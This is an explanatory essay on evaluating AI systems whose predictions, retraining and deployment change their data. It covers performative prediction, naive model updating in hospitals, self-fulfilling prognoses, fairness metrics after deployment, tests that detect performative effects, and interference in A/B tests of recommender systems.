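# Evaluating AI systems that are retrained, meet shifting data and change their environment

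## What does a test with everything else held fixed assume?

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system performs and what happens when people use it. Most evaluations are comparisons, such as between a new model and the old one, or between work with an AI assistant and work without it. The usual method is a held-fixed test, in which evaluators change one factor, assume that everything else stays the same and measure the difference.

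A test with everything else held fixed suits a drug whose formula never changes better than it suits many AI systems. Developers retrain and update these systems, and some, called adaptive systems, learn from their users. The data they receive also change over time, and the people around them adjust to them.

### Four forms of one idea

The most common machine learning test that holds everything but the model fixed is the benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an early benchmark that is now nearly solved, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small image. Every model is scored on the same held-out images with the same metric, so a difference in score comes from the models.

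An ablation is the same comparison within a single system. The researcher removes or replaces one component, retrains the system if necessary, and compares its score with the full version's.

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits a product's live users into two groups, gives one the current version and the other the new version over the same weeks, and compares an outcome such as how many users return. A randomised trial has the same structure, often with "no AI" as one of the conditions. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark scores model outputs against a fixed test set, while a trial assigns people to have AI access or not and measures the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing.

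A trial or an A/B test cannot hold everything else exactly fixed, because people differ. Instead, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and the test covers the same weeks for both.

### Potential outcomes, interventions and estimands

Suppose a radiologist reads a scan with the help of an AI tool. Let Y(1) be the result with the tool and Y(0) the result without it. Both are potential outcomes, meaning results that would occur under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. The tool's effect on this reading is Y(1) − Y(0). *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), a paper on accountability for AI systems, uses the same definition. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect for a single case.

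Averages are easier. *InferenceEvolve* (2026), a paper on automating causal estimation, gives the standard target, the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E means the average over a population. If a coin flip determines which scans get the tool, the average result among those scans is a fair estimate of the average if every scan had got it, and the average among the rest is a fair estimate of the average if none had. On a benchmark, the evaluator can run both models on the same image and see both outcomes, because a frozen model keeps no memory of the last image.

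The coin flip matters because setting a condition differs from observing who already has it. Users who choose a stronger language model may also bring harder questions. If they do, their average score is a poor guide to how the model would do for everyone. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), on comparing language models from usage records, writes the quantity of interest as E[Y(do(A = a))]. The "do" means that someone intervenes to set the model to *a* for the whole target population, whatever its members would have chosen.

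That expression is an estimand, the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate, stated before anyone picks a method. Medical researchers have worked on estimands more carefully than AI evaluators have. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues start with a population, the actions to compare and an outcome. Their example is the effect of semaglutide, compared with an older therapy, on the risk of cardiovascular disease among people with diabetes. The next step is to choose a causal contrast. The effect of assignment compares everyone assigned to the first treatment with everyone assigned to the second, whether or not they took it. The per-protocol effect compares what would happen if everybody followed the assigned treatment as the protocol describes it. If half the radiologists ignore an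 AI tool, the effect of giving them access may be far smaller than the effect of using it as instructed.

Hernán and colleagues also insist on a detailed description of the treatment. If the protocol tells patients to stop a drug when they have serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed it, while one who stops out of dislike for the doctor has departed from it. Similarly, an update halfway through a trial is a departure from the protocol if the treatment is "version 3.1 of the tool", but part of what the trial is evaluating if the treatment is "the tool as its vendor maintains it". An estimand that names only "the AI tool" doesn't specify which treatment is meant, so two readers can draw different conclusions from the same result.

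### What has to stay stable

The result of a test with everything else held fixed will hold after deployment only if the system, the data, and the response of people and institutions stay roughly as they were.

The simplest assumption is that the system stays the same, but users may soon have a different version from the one the evaluator measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study among the threats to its validity and advises researchers to pin the model version. Pinning protects the comparison within the study but doesn't show how the next version will perform.

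A benchmark score is an average error over a finite set of examples, which evaluators use to estimate the expected error on new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this step: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. The condition of one fixed distribution fails under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was built or tested on. Researchers usually classify these shifts by which part of the distribution changes, with X for the inputs and Y for the outcome to predict.

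- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the outcome for a given input stays as likely as before. A hospital starts to admit older patients, while the risk at each age stays the same.
- Label shift: the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome looks the same in the inputs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the case of two hospitals with different disease rates and identical symptoms.
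- Concept drift: the relation between input and outcome changes. The same paper's example is a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes.

Label shift can make a predictor's probabilities badly wrong. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and then used in an outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of the others do. In August, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia. If the outbreak raises the overall rate to 5% and the coughing rates in both groups stay the same, that chance rises to about 32%, so the predictor's August probabilities are far too low.

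*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different neural networks cope with change over time, notes that the types of shift usually occur in combination. The names of these types also describe what changed but not why, so they don't show whether the standard remedy, collecting new data and retraining, will work. The blog post *External Validity* argues that retraining works only if the inputs still contain enough information to predict the target. It will not fix a model whose target was a poor proxy from the start, or one that relied on a relationship that no longer holds. For example, writing assistants probably affected students' work very differently in 2020, when they suggested grammar fixes, than they did after ChatGPT arrived.

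People and institutions can also cause the data to shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers follow the prediction that the route jams. Researchers call this effect of a deployed model on what it predicts performativity. No stored dataset contains it, because the drivers in the data had never seen the prediction. A trial or an A/B test captures some of the response, but only at the scale of the test and during the few weeks it runs. If one driver in a hundred gets the new service, the recommended route stays clear. One participant's outcome may also depend on which version the others have, which statisticians call interference. Y(1), the participant's outcome with the new version, then no longer has a single value.

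### The gain at fixed data and the effect of the response

A little notation separates what a held-fixed test measures from what deployment brings. Write R(m, D) for the error of model m on data D. Let D_old be the data that arise while the old model is in use, and D_new the data that arise once the new one is. A held-fixed test measures

R(new, D_old) − R(old, D_old)

and deployment produces

R(new, D_new) − R(old, D_old).

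Since R is an error, a negative number is an improvement. Adding and subtracting R(new, D_old) splits the second quantity in two:

R(new, D_new) − R(old, D_old) = [R(new, D_old) − R(old, D_old)] + [R(new, D_new) − R(new, D_old)]

The first bracket is the gain at fixed data, which the held-fixed test measures. The second is the effect of the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the error of a deployed model in the same way. As they note, the result is a tautology, since it holds for any models and any data. They use it to show that a model can get a low error by predicting well under current conditions or by pushing the world towards data that are easier to predict.

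A new system can do better than the old one on existing data, then do worse once people respond to it. Suppose a company's old spam filter misses 10% of spam, and a new one misses only 5% on a sample of today's mail. The company installs the new filter, spammers notice that their messages no longer arrive and rewrite them, and the new filter then misses 12%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Change in missed spam |
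|---|---|---|
| Gain at fixed data (the test) | 5% − 10% | −5 points |
| Effect of the response | 12% − 5% | +7 points |
| Effect of deployment | 12% − 10% | +2 points |

The new filter gains 5 points in the test but loses 2 in deployment. The test result was still correct, because the filter was better on the mail received on the day of the test.

Repeating the test on fresh mail would not reveal the loss. Suppose the old filter would miss 20% of the rewritten spam. A new held-fixed test on current mail would then show the new filter missing 12%, which is 8 points better than the old one, although users see more spam than they did before the change. A company's error rate could climb over several such rounds even if a sound test supported every new version.

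Read as a causal claim, the split treats the whole change in the mail as a response to the new filter. If spammers were going to rewrite their messages anyway, part of the 7 points is ordinary drift, and before-and-after figures cannot separate that drift from the response to the filter. The notation also assumes that the tested model stays in use. If retraining turns it into a later model, the total has another term, R(later, D) − R(new, D), where D is the data at that point.

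Could a larger set of old data reveal the response in advance? In general it could not. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, a theoretical paper on forecasting in financial markets, proves this for a very simple case. Let the next price change be

Y = μ(H) + βA + noise

where H is the market's history, A is the trading that follows from the forecast, and β is the effect of that trading on the price. Before anyone trades on the model, A is zero. Every value of β then fits the historical record equally well, but the model's error in use depends on β. More history of the same kind adds nothing. Someone has to vary A, for instance at random, to find out. Schmitt therefore treats error on historical data and error in deployment as two different estimands, which seems the right way to put it. The gap between them is not noise that a bigger sample would remove.

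### The Lucas critique

Economists recognised this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the outcome it was meant to predict. Robert Lucas gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. They estimated the models' parameters from past data, then simulated a different policy with the same parameters. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise the decisions of people and firms, which depend on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the parameters.

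One of the examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In a simplified form of the model,

output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell at first whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising, so surprise inflation leads them to produce more. As long as expected inflation stays constant, the data show a stable relation between higher inflation and higher output. A government that tries to use this relation by raising inflation permanently also raises expected inflation. The gap between actual and expected inflation then returns to zero, and so does the extra output.

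Lucas accepted the models as short-term forecasting tools. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them and adjusting them after recent errors, much as machine-learning teams retrain on fresh data. But he argued that this accuracy gives no support to the models' simulations of a policy nobody has tried. He credited most of the idea to earlier economists, including Frank Knight and John Muth.

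The size of the response is an empirical question, and sometimes it may be small. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) used data from Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families on conditions such as school attendance. Machine-learning models, which do not represent people's decisions, predicted outcomes outside their training data better than an earlier economic model that did. The paper concludes that, at least for this kind of policy, the Lucas critique "may not be quantitatively significant". The result comes from one programme and depended on having plenty of data, but it is a reason not to assume that every intervention causes a large reaction.

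### What held-fixed tests still do well

None of this is an objection to a held-fixed test that is meant to estimate the first bracket. A benchmark is a cheap, repeatable way to learn which of several frozen models makes the fewest errors on a defined task, and it separates the effect of the model from everything else. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that, under the conditions above, scores can also be used in an ablation to show whether a particular architecture or training setting lowers the expected error.

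Model rankings are more stable than the scores behind them. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, by following the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a harder test, in which researchers built a dataset of noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same size. They trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch and again found the same ranking. According to the essay, this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

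These rankings come from data that no model has influenced. Whether they hold in deployment depends on the second bracket, and Schmitt gives a condition under which it can be ignored. The gap between historical and deployed error is small if the model's outputs lead to only small actions, or if the outcome barely responds to those actions, however complex the model is. Historical data can therefore be a reasonable test of a huge neural network that trades a tiny sum, but not of a simple rule that moves a large share of the market.

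## What happens when predictions change the outcomes they predict?

The response to a prediction sometimes affects the outcome too much to ignore. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a general theory of such cases and named it performative prediction.

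### Stable models and optimal models

As before, let R(m, D) be the error of model m on data D. Let D(m) be the data that arise while m is in use. The error users experience is R(m, D(m)), called the performative risk. Developers usually don't know D(m) before m is in use.

Most teams respond to shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the next model to those data and deploy it. This cycle can settle only on a model that retraining leaves unchanged, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk.

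- Stable: R(m, D(m)) ≤ R(m′, D(m)) for every other model m′
- Optimal: R(m, D(m)) ≤ R(m′, D(m′)) for every other model m′

The stable model is the best one for the data it produces. The definition of the optimal model also accounts for how a different model would have produced different data.

One of the paper's examples makes the difference concrete. Each case has a feature X, either +1 or −1, and the outcome occurs with probability

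½ + μX + εθX

The model predicts ½ + θX, where θ is the single number it learns. μX comes from the case itself, and εθX is the effect of the prediction. The table uses μ = ε = 0.2 and gives results for cases with X = +1.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate | Actual rate in use | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
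| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match what happens. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true rate is 77%, but still has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions push the true rate further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. If the outcome is default on a loan, the optimal model causes more defaults among these applicants than the stable one does. Both standards measure only prediction error, not whether people are better off.

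Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can retrain the model on the data it produced and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the data it would have produced.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so if

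ε < γ/β

The three quantities describe the data and the loss, which is the model's error on one case.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d. The measure of difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other.
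- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A γ-strongly convex loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl with one lowest point and a curvature of at least γ everywhere.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the bowl can change when the parameters or the data change.

If two successive models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd. That shift changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before, and if that ratio is below 1, the changes shrink toward zero. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds shrink them to about a thousandth of their original size.

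Under similar conditions, the distance between the stable model and the optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is small when the data respond weakly to the model (small ε) or the loss is strongly curved (large γ).

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. This can happen even when the response is very weak, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. In the paper's counterexample, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the new parameter. When θ is positive, the outcomes are positive and the best new parameter is −1. The outcomes then become negative and the best new parameter is 1, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Adding a quadratic penalty, a common practice in machine learning, makes the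 loss strongly convex.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the credit records of 18,357 people. They assumed that applicants adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Only the setting ε = 0.01 met the condition, but retraining also converged within a few rounds at other small values of ε. It failed to converge when ε was large.

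It is hard to say how much of this applies to large modern systems. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with the second problem by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that, in the basic theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed.

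### Retraining on the results of treatment

A simple medical example shows how retraining can go wrong. Suppose patients of a certain type have a 50% risk of a serious complication without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%.

| Version | Patients in the training data | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Risk in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untreated | 50% | Yes | 20% |
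| 2 | Treated because of version 1 | 20% | No | 50% |
| 3 | Untreated because of version 2 | 50% | Yes | 20% |

Every version of the model fits its training data perfectly but is wrong by 30 points in use. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above 30% leads to treatment that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other prediction leaves the risk at 50%. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because a tiny change in the prediction near the 30% threshold reverses the treatment decision.

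The harmful update would score better on a test that holds the data fixed. In the records collected under version 1, the complication rate is 20%. Version 2 predicts exactly that rate, while version 1's predictions look far too high. But replacing version 1 with version 2 then raises the rate from 20% to 50%.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. The first score estimates E[Y | X], the risk given a patient's features. The second estimates E[Y | X, do(first score)], the risk given those features when doctors also see the first score. The second score is correct as long as the first stays in use, but the update removes the first. They compare this to flu vaccination. Once most people have been vaccinated, flu looks like a minor risk, and someone who reads the new data naively could conclude that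 vaccination is unnecessary.

The mistake can also concern a single feature. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. If developers retrain on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the new score will underestimate the drug's danger.

Doctors may respond to risk by degrees instead of at a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so that

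actual risk = 50% − 0.6 × predicted risk

A prediction of 50% again lowers the risk to 20%. Successive versions then predict 50%, 20%, 38%, 27%, 34% and so on, and settle at about 31%. Liley and colleagues prove that if each extra point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by one point or more around the level where the two are equal, the predictions end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at that level. If the actual risk falls by less, they can converge. The theorem assumes new patients in each round and a score that fits its training data perfectly, so small samples or poor modelling do not cause the oscillation.

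Convergence does not necessarily benefit the patients. The stable score of 31% is accurate, but these patients had a risk of only 20% under the first version. Liley and colleagues define the goal as the fewest bad outcomes for a given cost of intervention, and they show by counterexample that naive updating can converge without reaching it. They also construct a case in which the fitting method improves with each version while accuracy in use gets worse. A hospital that saw this decline might reject an update that was better in every technical respect.

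Developers could instead model the treatment explicitly, which requires records of what doctors did and when, or keep a hold-out group of patients for whom nobody computes the score. Liley and colleagues also consider adding each new score to the old ones instead of replacing them. In the threshold example, version 1 would keep prompting treatment, and version 2 would correctly estimate the remaining risk at 20% and prompt nothing further. However, the added scores sometimes behaved chaotically in their simulations.

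Another option is to predict what would happen if nobody used the model. In the example, that figure is 50% in every round, so retraining should not change it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that such a predictor is stable under the paper's assumptions, although it does not minimise performative risk. It predicts a 50% complication rate for patients whose actual rate, with treatment, is 20%, but the 50% figure is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to treat.

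### Accurate models that do harm

Acting on a prediction can make it wrong, as in the treatment example, or make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Both are feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later receives, but only the first makes the model look inaccurate.

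The second kind is dangerous because harm can look like success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

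Some invented numbers show how this affects the usual measure of accuracy. Half the patients have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without therapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with therapy and 30% without it. Before the model, everyone received therapy.

The standard measure here is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Before deployment, the survival rates in the two groups are 70% and 50%, and the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards they are 70% and 30%, and the AUC rises to 0.70. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use has led to more deaths in the second group.

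van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak case. They assume one yes-or-no feature, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. If that outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment harms nobody, the AUC never falls after deployment. This holds whether the model's AUC on historical data was high or low, so validation on old records gives no warning. In their numerical experiments, harmful models of this kind appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

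Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on who receives treatment and what happened before:

| Who gets treatment now | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at low risk | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at low risk | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

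The table is exact only for this simple setting, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. But it does show that steady accuracy doesn't prove a model is working.

Calibration is no more reliable. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is because if a group's outcome rate matches the prediction both before and after deployment, using the model did not change that rate.

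Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might offer it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, which would exclude people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would receive the treatment.

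### Fair in training, unfair in use

Before deploying a model, developers often check that it treats groups equally. Many of these checks compare predictions with outcomes, so they have the same weakness as accuracy. Equalised odds, for example, requires the same false positive and false negative rates in each group. Equality of predictive values requires that a given prediction be correct equally often in each group.

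*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can lose both properties just because decisions change, even if the population stays exactly the same. Changing decisions is usually the purpose of introducing a model.

Their simulated example concerns loans and home ownership. In one group 80% of applicants have a high income, and in the other 60%. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies their odds by ten, raising the share to about 81%. Lenders initially approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. About 45% of them then become homeowners, so a model that uses only income predicts that low-income applicants won't. That prediction is correct for about 55% of them in either group.

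Suppose lenders use the model to find people who need help, and start approving 80% of low-income applicants in the poorer group. About 71% of these applicants then become homeowners, so the negative prediction is correct for only 29% of them. In the other group it is still correct for 55%. The model no longer has equal predictive values across the two groups, even though the model and the applicants are the same as before.

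It is debatable whether this is unfair. The gap opened because lenders helped the disadvantaged group, and the more they helped, the worse the measure became. The example doesn't show that anyone was harmed, but it does show that the measure is unreliable once decisions respond to the model.

Demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group, still holds after the change because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measures based on potential outcomes under a fixed decision. For the loan model, the relevant outcome could be whether the applicant would own a home without a loan. A negative prediction is then correct for 70% of low-income applicants in both groups, before and after deployment. But nobody observes this outcome for people who receive the loan, so an evaluator has to estimate it from applicants who don't, and assume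 that the records include everything that influenced both the approval and the outcome.

### Testing whether a prediction affects its own outcome

All these problems depend on whether predictions affect outcomes in a given setting, which developers may not know. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for outcome performativity, in which the prediction for a case changes the outcome of that same case. Developers can run the test, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), while they collect data, before they have trained a model.

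Comparing outcomes after different predictions can't by itself show whether the predictions affected them. Suppose 60% of patients with a "high risk" prediction die, compared with 10% of those with a "low risk" prediction. A competent doctor or model gives the high-risk label to sicker patients, who would die more often even if nobody read the label. The better the predictor, the more the two groups differ from the start, and the more likely the comparison is to show an effect that isn't there.

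OPAB removes the difference by choosing the predictions at random:

1. Take a set of cases, and for each one flip a coin to decide whether the prediction is 0 or 1.
2. Let people act on the prediction as they normally would.
3. Record whether the outcome occurs.
4. Count the outcomes in each group, and use a chi-squared test to see whether the two rates differ by more than chance would explain.

OPAB is in effect a randomised trial in which the prediction is the treatment, so a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level is evidence that predictions affect outcomes.

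How many cases does it need? Let p₀ and p₁ be the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, with N cases in each group. If the observed rates equal p₀ and p₁ exactly, the chi-squared statistic is

χ² = 2N(p₀ − p₁)² / [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²]

The result is significant when the statistic exceeds 3.841. Gower-Winter and Krempl set it equal to that threshold and solve for N:

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

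For rates of 30% and 40%, the top bracket is 1.4 − 0.49 = 0.91 and the bottom one is 0.02, which gives about 175 cases per group. That is too few for a dependable test, although the paper presents N as the estimated minimum for detection. A typical result would lie right at the threshold, so the test would detect the difference only about half the time (roughly 50% power). Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which takes around 360 cases per group.

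Detecting small effects takes many more cases, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. For rates of 30% and 31%, the formula gives about 16,300 cases per group, again for only 50% power. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. A negative result from a small test is therefore only weak evidence that there is no effect.

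### How well OPAB works

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects to six public datasets, including ones on breast cancer, income and loan approval, and ran the test on a tenth of each. Detection improved with more cases and stronger effects, as the formula implies.

They also used real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommendations at random positions on the page. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in 52% of random samples of 100,000 but only 9% of samples of 10,000. In the women's data, the test detected an effect in at most about 4% of samples.

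This is a fair demonstration that the statistics work on real records. It is weaker evidence about predictions, because a position on a web page is not a forecast. The conclusions that position matters to men and that it does not matter to women both come from the same test, and neither has been confirmed independently.

OPAB also assumes that predictions have the same effect in all cases. Suppose a "high risk" label raises the outcome rate from 30% to 40% in half of the patients and lowers it from 40% to 30% in the other half. The average rate is then 35% with or without the label, so OPAB detects no effect, even though the label changes the rate in both halves. A positive result would still be valid, but a negative one cannot rule out effects that cancel out. The test also needs reliable outcome records, and if outcomes take years to appear, the results will too.

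The most serious drawback is ethical. In medicine, a random prediction could send a patient who might recover to palliative care, or put one who is certain to die through painful treatment. If the outcome in the example is death and each group has 360 patients, the group with the 40% rate would have about 36 more deaths than the other. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that such a test may be impossible to justify. They suggest that where random predictions are unethical and the effects may be subtle, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless other methods can detect those effects. Random assignment does almost no harm when the choice is between layouts for a shop page.

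### Detecting effects on later cases

Predictions can also change which cases arrive next. If a bank starts to approve a certain kind of applicant, more such people may apply. An earlier method, CheckerBoard detection, looks for this effect in a live stream of cases and can run alongside a deployed model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect performative drift, to distinguish it from drift that would have happened anyway.

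The method divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. For a set number of cases, everyone in one band gets a prediction of 1 and everyone in the next gets 0, whatever the model predicts. Then the assigned predictions switch. If predictions attract similar cases, more cases should arrive from the bands assigned the attractive prediction, and this concentration should move when the assignments switch. Ordinary drift is unlikely to follow this schedule. Finally, a statistical test compares the shifts after correct predictions with those after incorrect ones.

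In simulations, the method usually detected strong performative drift and handled most ordinary drift. It worked less well when sudden changes came more often than the labels switched. It raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but 20% is far above the rate of about 1% that their significance level should allow.

Running the method alongside a working model makes detection harder. When a random share of cases went to a model that itself caused drift, detection became noticeably worse once that share reached 25%. Such a model soon pushes the stream into a stable state, which leaves no drift to detect. A developer who waits to test a system until it has settled may therefore wrongly conclude that it has no effect on its data.

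Standard drift detectors do not solve this problem. ADWIN, which monitors the data for changes, was better than CheckerBoard at detecting drift caused by the model, but cannot distinguish this from other drift. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, missed the model's effect in every simulation because self-fulfilling predictions need not raise the error rate and can even lower it.

CheckerBoard and OPAB detect different effects of a model's predictions. If a credit model attracted a different set of applicants but left each applicant's chance of default unchanged, CheckerBoard might detect the change and OPAB would not. If the model raised defaults through higher interest rates without changing who applied, the reverse would be true. Both methods require deliberately wrong predictions for some real cases, and both work poorly when one outcome is rare. On a dataset of credit card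 transactions in which only 0.172% were fraudulent, CheckerBoard failed to detect the drift at any strength that Gower-Winter and colleagues tried.

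## Why can an A/B test of two learning systems mislead?

An A/B test captures some of the response to a new system, but it runs two systems side by side. If both learn during the test, each can change the other's results.

Comparing two groups of users shows what a full rollout would do only if each user's outcome depends on that user's own version and not on anyone else's. Donald Rubin named this two-part condition the stable unit treatment value assumption.

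- No interference between units. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, repeats Rubin's example of a field trial in which rain washes fertiliser from one plot onto the next. The untreated plot then grows better, and the fertiliser seems to do less than it does.
- No hidden treatments: each condition is a single thing. *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption* explains that if one label covers several versions of a treatment, a person may have more than one potential outcome under that label.

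Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that a user sees, often break both parts. They learn from what users do with their recommendations, and in a test the records from both groups usually go into one training set for both models. What one group does therefore affects what the other group sees, which is interference. The new algorithm is also trained partly on data from the old algorithm's users, so the version tested differs from the one that would serve everyone after a rollout.

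Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a platform that ranks videos by predicting whether the user will finish them and how long the user will watch. A new version gives more weight to watching time, so it recommends more long videos. Long videos then make up more of the shared training data, which changes the predictions for both groups. The control group therefore no longer shows how the old version would behave alone.

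Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025). Stopping retraining during the test may not prevent this bias. Jeunen points out that a fixed model can still use features, such as numerical summaries of each item, that the platform keeps updating with data from both groups.

Companies have good reasons to pool the data anyway. One shared database is simpler to run, and large models need as many examples as they can get. According to Jeunen, companies also tend to care more about improving a metric than about measuring each improvement accurately.

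### The total treatment effect

A company that plans to replace one algorithm with another wants to know the total treatment effect, the difference between a world where everyone gets the new system and one where everyone gets the old. Brennan and colleagues write it, for user i at time t, as

τ_it = Y_it(1, d*_t(**1**, d₁)) − Y_it(0, d*_t(**0**, d₁))

Y_it is the user's outcome, and the 1 or 0 that follows indicates which algorithm the user gets. d₁ is the data available when the test begins. d*_t is the data available at time t, which depends on d₁ and on the algorithm that every user has had since then. The bold **1** means everyone has had the new algorithm, and the bold **0** means everyone has had the old one.

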